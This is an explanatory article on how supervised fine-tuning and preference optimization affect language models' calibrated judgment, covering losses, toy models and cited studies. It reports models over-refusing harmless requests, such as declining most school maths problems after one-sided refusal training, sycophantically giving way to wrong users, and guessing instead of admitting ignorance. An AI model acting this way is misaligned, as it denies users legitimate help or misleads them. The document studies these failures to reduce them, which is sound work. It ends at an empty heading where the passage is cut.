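# Imitation fine-tuning and preference optimization: what each does to a language model's calibrated judgments

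## What are imitation fine-tuning, preference optimization and calibrated judgment?

Imitation fine-tuning and preference optimization are two ways to further train a language model that can already produce fluent text. In imitation fine-tuning, better known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers and training raises their probability. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The best-known preference method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers of chat assistants routinely apply SFT and then some kind of preference training. They rely on both to shape behaviour that nobody can write a fixed rule for, such as when to refuse a request or give way to a user who objects.

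Such behaviour is good only if it varies with the case. Refusing is right for some requests and wrong for others, and a model that gets both sorts right has calibrated judgment. A small, targeted training set can damage that judgment, and researchers disagree about which method damages it more. The word "calibration" adds to the confusion because much of the literature uses it to mean the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

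### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. A whole answer has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it as

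$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_k$ its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before that one, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are tiny, so the formulas use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible answers still add up to one, so any answer that gains probability takes it from others.

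A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pre-trained model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", may continue with questions about other capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training follows, often with reinforcement learning after it. In that last stage, the model produces answers, a program checks them (a mathematical result, say, or a piece of code), and training makes answers like those that passed more likely.

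Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and checkpoints from every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two shorter stages of further pre-training, then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all the pre-training took about 47 of the 56 days, and the stages that turned the model into an assistant took about nine.

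The order is a convention, and developers depart from it. According to Lambert's survey of recipes, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations before its preference stages. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs. DeepSeek R1 put a large reinforcement-learning stage between two rounds of SFT. By 2026 several laboratories were training a set of specialist models and merging them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns from the probabilities its teachers assign to that text. Ettinger and colleagues trained a variant of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning straight from the pre-trained model, without SFT or DPO. A researcher who "applies SFT" to a released model is usually adding a stage to a model that has already been through several, and the damage or repair that follows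 depends partly on those earlier stages.

### The SFT loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For SFT it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts and example answers, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $t$ is a token's position in the answer. Pre-training uses the same loss. The practical difference, Lambert explains, is that developers mask the prompt in SFT, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

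Each token adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss. A token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss comes mostly from the places where the example differs from what the model would have written. A gradient step adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This makes each token of the example more probable after the tokens that precede it, and reduces the total probability of the competing tokens by the same amount. The loss contains no information about which competing tokens were good answers and which were bad.

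KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, $P$, is from another, $Q$. It is the average of $\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ over answers $y$ drawn from $P$. It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change its value. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that minimizing the SFT loss also minimizes the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's, because the two quantities differ only by a constant. SFT therefore trains the model to match the frequencies in the dataset. If 70% of the examples for some kind of question give answer A and 30% give answer B, the best-fitting model gives A a probability of 0.7. Whether those frequencies also match the ones in the world depends on who put the dataset together and how.

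### The DPO loss

Preference training used to take two steps. Developers first trained a reward model, a separate network that learned from human comparisons to score answers. Then they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

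Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each unit of KL divergence from that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model.

Their argument begins with the exact solution of this problem, which is the reference model reweighted by the reward: $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it at reasonable cost. But the equation also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model: an answer's reward is $\beta$ times the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the reference model's, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. The standard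 model of human comparisons, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) \big) \Big]$$

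The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now holds prompts, each with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The symbol $\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model that preference training starts from. The loss therefore depends on how much training has changed each answer's probability, not on how high that probability is. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

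Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. A weight between 0 and 1 scales this push and is large when the model, relative to the reference model, still favors the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the weight is 0.5. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 5 while that of the rejected answer has fallen by 15. The number inside $\sigma$ is now 0.1 × 20 = 2, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13 and the weight has dropped to 0.12, so this pair has little further influence. If the log-probability of the chosen answer had instead fallen by 5 and that of the rejected answer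 by 25, the number inside $\sigma$ and the loss would be the same. DPO can therefore widen the gap between the two answers while both become less probable, an effect that Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement.

### Where the answers come from

Training answers are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them and off-policy if they came from any other source ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model). In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the developer samples two answers per prompt from the reference model and asks people which is better, so the pairs start out on-policy. They become less so as the model changes, so variants such as online DPO draw fresh answers during training. Many developers reuse public datasets instead. If the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the chosen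 answers, which reduces the mismatch between the two models.

Researchers have not settled how much on-policy pairs matter. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 work in 2024 suggested that some of the answers had to come from the model itself. A year later, Olmo 3 and another open model, SmolLM 3, were trained according to a different theory, delta learning, in which the contrast between the answers in a pair matters more than where they came from. For both models, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model about a fiftieth of that size.

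The source of demonstrations can make a large difference. Xie and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on the original solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they instead trained it with the same loss on correct solutions it had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. Preference pairs are often at least partly on-policy, while demonstrations usually are not, so a comparison of SFT and DPO that doesn't control for the source of the answers may be measuring the effect of the source.

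### Judgment and its two error rates

Measuring a model's judgment takes two error rates, one for each kind of mistake. For refusals, these are how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses all of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones makes no mistakes on the first set and is wrong on every request in the second. A safety test made only of harmful requests would rank this useless model first.

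Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define two error rates for refusals. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which it gives an unsafe answer. They measured both for 21 models with downloadable weights. The figures below come from OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that look dangerous.

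| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was close to zero (−0.03). Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts yet complies with more than a tenth of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both. Al Hasan and Biswas used other language models as judges, which agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance, so the figures in the right-hand column are less reliable.

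*RefusalBench* (2025) reports less encouraging results on a different judgment, whether to decline a question that the supplied text cannot answer. GPT-4o wrongly declined 62.8% of the time and missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, while o4-mini wrongly declined 17.8% of the time and missed 21.5%. *RefusalBench* treats this as a trade-off that current models cannot avoid. Qwen-2.5-7B's results suggest that a model can avoid it, at least for harmful requests.

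A model can also make two errors when a user challenges its answer, giving way when it shouldn't or holding firm when it should change, though researchers have been slower to count both. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) defines sycophancy as adopting the user's answer when that answer is wrong, and stubbornness as keeping the original answer when a supplied text supports a different one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) observes that studies of sycophancy mostly count the correct answers that a model abandons under challenge, and adds the rate at which a challenge leads it to correct a mistake. The two papers measure the failure to change an answer differently, since the stubbornness test leaves out answers that were wrong to begin with. Either measure would detect a model that had stopped being sycophantic only because it had stopped changing its answers.

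In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist bad arguments got better at resisting them but lost the ability to accept good ones. Training only on acceptance had the reverse effect. Replacing one error with its opposite is overcorrection, and detecting it requires measuring the rates of both errors.

### Confidence, ECE and AUROC

The other meaning of calibration concerns how sure a model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition: when a calibrated model assigns confidence $p$ to a set of answers, a fraction $p$ of them are correct. This is separate from accuracy, so a model that is wrong 30% of the time is still perfectly calibrated if it always reports 70% confidence.

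The confidence figure can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or from asking the model to state a percentage. Users also infer the model's confidence from behaviour such as hedging. These signals can disagree within one model, so a result about token probabilities may not apply to the confidence users see in the text. For free-form answers, which can be correctly worded in many ways, Xie and colleagues ask the model whether its own answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the confidence figure.

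The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

If a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are right, all ten fall into one bin. Accuracy in that bin is 0.6 and average confidence is 0.9, so the ECE is the difference, 0.3.

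AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The ten answers above all have the same confidence, so their AUROC is 0.5. If the model had instead put 94% on the six right answers and 84% on the four wrong ones, AUROC would be 1.0, because every right answer would outrank every wrong one. Average confidence would still be 90%, and ECE with a single bin would still be 0.3. (With one bin for each confidence level, ECE would be 0.37. This sensitivity to the choice of bins is a known weakness of ECE.) If the model had put 60% on all ten answers, ECE would be zero and AUROC would be 0.5, because its confidence would match its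 overall accuracy but would not help to find the four errors.

There is little evidence about how well calibrated the most widely used models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most of what researchers know comes from experiments on smaller open models.

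### Which calibration?

The two meanings of calibrated judgment overlap a little, since a refusal or a hedge is also a sign of doubt. But a model could have ideal probabilities on multiple-choice questions and still refuse every request that mentions a knife. Neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss makes a model that is calibrated in one sense calibrated in the other. SFT matches the frequencies in its data, which is good for confidence when the data are representative. But if the dataset contains only refusals, a model that fits it perfectly always refuses and no longer judges when it should. DPO has no such frequencies to match, so the model's probabilities can drift towards overconfidence. However, a preference pair that ranks an answer above a refusal can teach the model the distinction that the demonstrations left out.

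Xie and colleagues trained models on identical data and measured an ECE of 0.034 after SFT and 0.117 after DPO, with AUROC at 0.879 and 0.785, so SFT was clearly better on confidence. Those figures don't measure when either model refuses or gives in. Preference training doesn't reliably do less harm to judgment, either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled at the DPO stage. The same method can improve one kind of calibration and harm the other, so any claim that SFT or DPO "preserves calibration" has to specify whether that means the two error rates of a judgment or the match between confidence and accuracy.

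## Why can a small one-sided set of demonstrations make a model give the same answer everywhere?

Suppose a developer has a chatbot that backs down too easily when users object to its answers, a habit that earlier preference training may have encouraged. To fix this, the developer could collect conversations in which the user's objection is wrong, write replies that politely hold firm, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Every reply in this dataset is correct, but the dataset is one-sided because the user is never right, so a model can fit it perfectly by holding firm against every objection.

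### A model with two parameters

A toy model shows how this happens. Let $s$ be 1 if the user's correction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the probability that the model accepts the correction be

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(b + a\,s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The quantity $b + a\,s$ is the log-odds of accepting, which means the logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing. The parameter $b$ sets how readily the model accepts corrections in general, and $a$ sets how much more readily it accepts right ones.

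A model that starts with $b = -1$ and $a = 2$ accepts 27% of wrong corrections and 73% of right ones. Suppose we then apply SFT with demonstrations of resisting wrong corrections. Since $s = 0$ in all of them, the loss on each is $-\log(1 - \sigma(b))$, which doesn't depend on $a$. Gradient steps therefore lower $b$ and leave $a$ unchanged.

| $b$ (with $a = 2$) | Loss per demonstration | Wrong corrections accepted | Right corrections accepted |
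|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.31 | 27% | 73% |
| −2 | 0.13 | 12% | 50% |
| −3 | 0.05 | 5% | 27% |
| −4 | 0.02 | 2% | 12% |

By the last row, the model accepts almost no wrong corrections, but it also rejects 88% of the right ones. The rate of accepting wrong corrections fell by 25 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting right ones rose by 61. The log-odds of acceptance fell by 3 in both cases, but a given change in log-odds changes a probability most near one half, and only the acceptance rate for right corrections crossed that point. The developer gets no warning, because the training loss falls throughout and scores on a held-out test of more wrong corrections would steadily improve.

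The model can still tell the two cases apart as well as before, because the odds of accepting a right correction are still $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the odds of accepting a wrong one. Training has only moved the threshold. Preference pairs drawn solely from wrong corrections would also move only $b$.

Adding demonstrations of accepting right corrections changes the outcome, because each one raises both $a$ and $b$. At the starting values, one such example pushes $b$ up exactly as much as one example of resisting a wrong correction pushes it down, so a first step on equal numbers of both changes only $a$. With further training, the model moves towards about $b = -3$ and $a = 6$, where it accepts 5% of wrong corrections and 95% of right ones.

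### What decides how far the change spreads

The toy model's collapse depends on how $s$ encodes whether a correction is right. With the same data, loss and initial behaviour, the collapse doesn't happen if $s$ is +1 for a right correction and −1 for a wrong one. At $b = 0$ and $a = 1$, the model again accepts 73% of right corrections and 27% of wrong ones. But a demonstration of resisting a wrong correction now lowers $b$ and raises $a$ by equal amounts, so the log-odds of accepting wrong corrections, $b - a$, fall, while the log-odds for right ones, $b + a$, stay the same. At $b = -1.5$ and $a = 2.5$, the model accepts 2% of wrong corrections and still accepts 73% of right ones.

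The two versions represent prompts differently. In the first, a wrong correction has the features (1, 0) and a right one has (1, 1), where the leading 1 multiplies $b$. In the second, the features are (1, −1) and (1, 1). For any model of this type, a gradient step on prompt $x$ changes the log-odds on another prompt $x'$ in proportion to the dot product of their features, $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$. In the first version, the dot product between a wrong correction and a right one is 1, the same as between a wrong correction and itself, so the whole change carries over. In the second version it is 0, so none of the change carries over. The spillover therefore depends on how much the model's internal features for the two kinds of prompt overlap.

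A language model isn't linear in fixed features, but for a small training step a similar rule holds, with gradients in place of features. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write it as

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the probability of the same answer to another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to $K$, the overlap between the gradients of the model's outputs on the two prompts. One study estimated $K$ while training a model to refuse harmful requests, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The overlap between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high and stayed fairly steady, so SFT did little to separate the two.

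These estimates cover only the first token of the answer. They also reduce the matrix $K$ to its overall size and lose its direction, which matters because a large negative overlap would protect the look-alikes. The refusal rates that Lu and colleagues measured show that the spillover was in the harmful direction.

### Models trained to resist their users

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for this overcorrection directly in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly, added a user's tentative suggestion of the correct answer ("I think the answer is …, I am not sure"), and counted how often the model accepted it. The SFT models had learned from a synthetic dataset that teaches models to disagree with incorrect claims. For comparison, they also tested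 an untrained model prompted to think step by step, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that favors answers that score higher than others sampled for the same prompt. The last column shows their own method, SMART, which searches for lines of reasoning that reduce the model's uncertainty about the right answer and then rewards them.

| Valid corrections accepted | Step-by-step prompting, no training | SFT on anti-sycophancy data | GRPO | SMART |
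|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 35.2% | 47.8% | 72.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9% | 27.4% | 35.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 79.6% |

After SFT, all three models rejected more than half of the correct answers that users offered them. It is unclear how much of this SFT caused, because the comparison includes no figure for the untrained model with an ordinary prompt. The nearest substitute is step-by-step prompting, which may itself make a model more agreeable, since it lowered the accuracy of two of the three models on the separate test of wrong suggestions.

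SFT made the models only a little better at resisting wrong suggestions. When users suggested wrong answers, the original models were right only 6.8% to 11.5% of the time, and SFT raised this to between 20.1% and 23.8%. Without any suggestion, they were right about half the time. Models trained with GRPO resisted wrong suggestions better than the SFT models and accepted more valid ones, but they still rejected about half or more of the valid ones, so overcorrection isn't unique to imitation.

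*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, a study of models that answer questions about images, has the baseline the SMART test lacks. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) built an SFT dataset in which the user's message is misleading and the reply always follows the image. They then measured two rates on yes-or-no questions. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially right answers that the model abandons when the user holds a wrong opinion. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it fixes when the user is right.

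| Model | Training | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Score with no user opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.00% | 34.39% | 1846.5 |
| | SFT | 0.55% | 6.18% | 1753.7 |
| | Reflective tuning | 3.47% | 28.86% | 1827.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 19.34% | 41.73% | 1442.2 |
| | SFT | 0.55% | 2.17% | 1320.1 |
| | Reflective tuning | 6.61% | 25.20% | 1405.8 |

SFT nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it also removed most of the models' tendency to accept corrections. The toy model gives a rough estimate of this spillover if the two rates are treated as acceptance probabilities. SFT lowered Qwen2-VL's log-odds of accepting a wrong opinion by 3.3 and of accepting a right one by 2.1, so nearly two-thirds of the change carried over. For LLaVA, the log-odds fell by 3.8 and 3.5, so more than nine-tenths carried over. This is only an approximation because the two rates come from different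 questions, those the model first got right and those it first got wrong. Both models behaved much more like the toy model with full spillover than with none.

Even the smallest training set that Pi and colleagues tried, with 8,000 examples, cut Qwen2-VL's correction rate to 2.55%. With 30,000 examples, the rate was still only 6.18%.

An overall score would have hidden this. Before SFT, Qwen2-VL scored 1260.6 when the user suggested a wrong answer and 2024.7 when the user suggested the right one. Afterwards it scored 1746.6 and 1773.8, so the user's opinion had little effect. The total over all the test conditions went up because the first gain outweighed the second loss. But the model also got worse at questions where the user offered no opinion. The toy model can't explain that loss, because those questions had no correction to accept or reject.

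The reflective tuning in the table is imitation too. Its demonstrations include both misleading and corrective users, and in each one the assistant describes the image, works out which kind of user it is dealing with, and then answers. When Pi and colleagues left out the middle step, Qwen2-VL's correction rate dropped from 28.86% to 10.22%. The written reasoning seems to help considerably, perhaps because it makes the difference between the two kinds of user explicit before the model answers.

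### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Refusal training has the same structure, with harmful requests in place of mistaken users. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) popularized an easy way to make a model safer by adding some harmful prompts, paired with refusals, to an ordinary set of instructions and answers. It also reported that too much of this safety data made models refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

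Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, but the ordinary examples did not confine the refusals to harmful prompts. After training, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

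The examples' similarity to the harmful prompts matters more than their number. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also contains harmless elements, such as an office, a cabinet and a polite request for instructions, and SFT teaches the model to associate refusal with all of these. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove only the harmful intent from each training prompt, which turned this request into a question about how to open the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.63% of these stripped prompts before training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone.

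Even when harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in the loss, the model refused 71.37% of the stripped prompts. The rate fell to 45.38% when GPT-4o reworded those prompts so freely that some of the original people, objects and actions were gone. The model thus refused more often when the prompts were more like the training data, as the overlap rule predicts.

Xue and colleagues then compared about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 harmless examples built from the stripped prompts, each with a helpful answer. They tried each source with both SFT and reinforcement learning from a rule-based reward.

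| Training of Llama 3 8B | General requests refused | School maths refused | Database queries refused | Hard look-alikes refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | 0.00% | 0.80% | 16.83% | 85.71% |
| SFT, 22,000 generic examples | 57.22% | 95.75% | 99.10% | 99.85% | 1.36% |
| SFT, 248 matched examples | 21.11% | 0.99% | 5.40% | 59.21% | 7.95% |
| Reinforcement learning, generic | 6.67% | 0.00% | 2.10% | 98.48% | 8.22% |
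| Reinforcement learning, matched | 4.44% | 0.00% | 1.30% | 57.09% | 25.33% |

Even after seeing 22,000 ordinary questions and answers, the model declined 96% of grade-school maths problems, which is very close to giving the same answer everywhere. The 248 matched examples nearly eliminated this failure, with a modest loss of safety. But the model still refused 59% of the hard look-alikes from OR-Bench, compared with 17% before training. These figures come from searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a crude method but adequate for differences this large.

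The lower rows separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. After reinforcement learning with generic examples, the model still answered maths and database queries, nearly all of which it had refused after SFT. But it refused almost as many hard look-alikes as it did after SFT. Changing the method limited how far the refusals spread, but reducing them on the prompts nearest the boundary required matched data.

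The toy model also helps to interpret *RefusalBench*, which tests whether models decline questions that the supplied text can't answer. The test takes questions that leading models answer correctly and introduces flaws into the question or the text. A model should still answer if the flaw is slight and decline if it is serious. Across models, the rates of false and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78. The toy model would produce this pattern if models differed mostly in $b$, with GPT-4o at the cautious end. Differences in $a$ would move both error rates in the same direction and weaken the correlation, which may be why Al Hasan and Biswas found no correlation across their 21 models for harmful requests.

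*RefusalBench* also compares checkpoints of OLMo 2, an earlier generation of Olmo, from before and after DPO. At every size, DPO increased the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined for the right reason, by a factor of 3.4 at 7 billion parameters. It also improved answers to the answerable questions at every size except 7 billion. A lower threshold for declining can't by itself improve both results, so DPO probably made most of these models better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They were still poor at it, and the 32-billion-parameter model declined correctly only 19.3% of the time. Because OLMo 2's DPO stage follows SFT, the comparison shows what preference training adds to imitation, but not what more or better demonstrations would have done.

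### Demonstrations from both sides

Imitation may still be able to teach a judgment. The collapse in the toy model came from data with only one value of $s$, so the natural fix to try is adding demonstrations with the other. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for refusals, using about 16,000 generated prompts that look harmful but aren't. One language model wrote prompts to provoke refusals, and others checked that the prompts were harmless. The example answers explain the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, help with the safe one and warn about the other.

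They mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 general ones and applied SFT to five pre-trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The baseline was SFT on the general examples alone. For Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless look-alikes that the model did not refuse outright rose from 57.37% to 98.82% on their own test and from 44.58% to 64.67% on OR-Bench's hard prompts. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 65.54% to 99.24% and from 53.30% to 77.48% on the same two tests. Both models handled harmful prompts as safely as before or slightly more so.

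The scoring leaves some doubt about what the models learned. Zhang and colleagues sort responses into refusals, full compliance and "safe partial compliance", which means engaging with the request while avoiding anything harmful. Partial compliance counts as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. A model could therefore get full marks on both tests by giving the same careful, two-sided answer to every sensitive prompt, without distinguishing harmless prompts from harmful ones. The training examples demonstrate this style of answer. It may well be a better uniform answer than a refusal, but determining whether it amounts to calibrated judgment would require separate figures for full and partial compliance.

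The FalseReject results for reasoning models show a sign of this spreading. After SFT on general reasoning examples, Llama 3 8B responded safely to only 17.12% of the harmful prompts in one standard test. When FalseReject examples were added to the training data, the figure was 100%, even though the added prompts were all meant to be harmless. The cautious form of answer had spread from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the harmful prompts themselves, through the same overlap that spreads refusals from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

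Data from both sides doesn't always help so much. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used SFT as a baseline for a new method called ACTOR. It trained chat models that already refused too much on a mix of harmful prompts, 210 ordinary prompts and 100 harmless look-alikes. SFT raised Llama 2 7B's average compliance on five sets of look-alikes from 61.53% to 81.28%, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed near 99%. The same procedure raised Gemma 7B's compliance only from 71.76% to 72.53%.

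ACTOR, which uses no example answers, did better on both models, with 90.74% and 77.01%. Dabas and colleagues first find a "refusal direction" in one layer of the network that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then train that layer to shift harmless prompts back along this direction and harmful ones further forward. The further a prompt already lies along the direction, the more it moves. When the researchers shifted every prompt by the same amount, which is close to changing only $b$, the model's output became nonsense.

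ACTOR stayed ahead of SFT as the number of look-alikes in the training set varied, including with only 25 of them, and with 10 it still reached 89.65% on Llama 2. So the advantage of training on internal features held when examples were scarce. But the comparison used only one SFT setup, with a learning rate a hundred times higher than ACTOR's, so it doesn't show how well a more carefully tuned SFT baseline would have done.

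How developers select the second side of the data can also weaken it. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to get on-policy demonstrations for harmless prompts that are worded like attacks. The developer samples four answers per prompt from the model, discards the refusals and trains on one of the remaining answers. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 9% of the prompts yielded no usable answer. If refusals fell at random, all four attempts would fail for only about one prompt in a thousand, so the model must refuse some prompts almost every time. The procedure drops these prompts from the training set, although demonstrations of answering them would teach the model the most.

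Lu and colleagues got only modest gains from adding 250 look-alikes to their mixture of ordinary examples and refusals. Compliance on OR-Bench rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5 7B, didn't change for Llama 3 8B and fell slightly for the smallest model. The look-alikes came from a separate test collection and had no particular connection to the harmful prompts in the training set, unlike the 248 examples that worked well for Xue and colleagues.

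They then tried to reduce the overlap directly. Before SFT, they used the same look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts to train a middle layer of the network to represent the two kinds differently. The gradient overlap between them fell substantially. After SFT on the original one-sided refusals, the refusals spread much less. Compliance on OR-Bench was 71% for Qwen2.5 7B and 85% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 34% and 59% after the same SFT without the preparatory stage. That stage lowered safety by one or two percentage points. It also reduced Llama 3 8B's general ability, including a drop from 56% to 51% on a test of harder science questions.

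## When do demonstrations teach a model to guess instead of admitting ignorance?

Unlike the one-sided datasets, which did harm by leaving out cases, ordinary questions and answers can do harm because the person who wrote an answer may have known something the model doesn't. Suppose a demonstration correctly gives an obscure composer's year of birth as 1847. A model with no information about the composer could produce that year only by luck, but the demonstration still teaches it to answer such questions with a year.

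### Copying an answer without the knowledge behind it

Guessing lowers the SFT loss here. Suppose the model puts 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100 plausible years. The demonstrated year, 1847, has a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. If training moves all the probability from "I don't know" evenly to the years, the probability of 1847 rises to 0.01 and the loss falls to 4.6. The model still has no information about the composer, and it now gives a wrong year 99% of the time. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations.

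Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021) put the argument in general form. The demonstrator's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on information $h$ that the model lacks, so the best imitation averages over what $h$ might be:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

Drawing an answer from this distribution amounts to guessing $h$ and then answering as confidently as someone who had observed it. Conversely, a model that knows more than the demonstrator can learn to ask for information it doesn't need.

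### What happens when a model learns new facts

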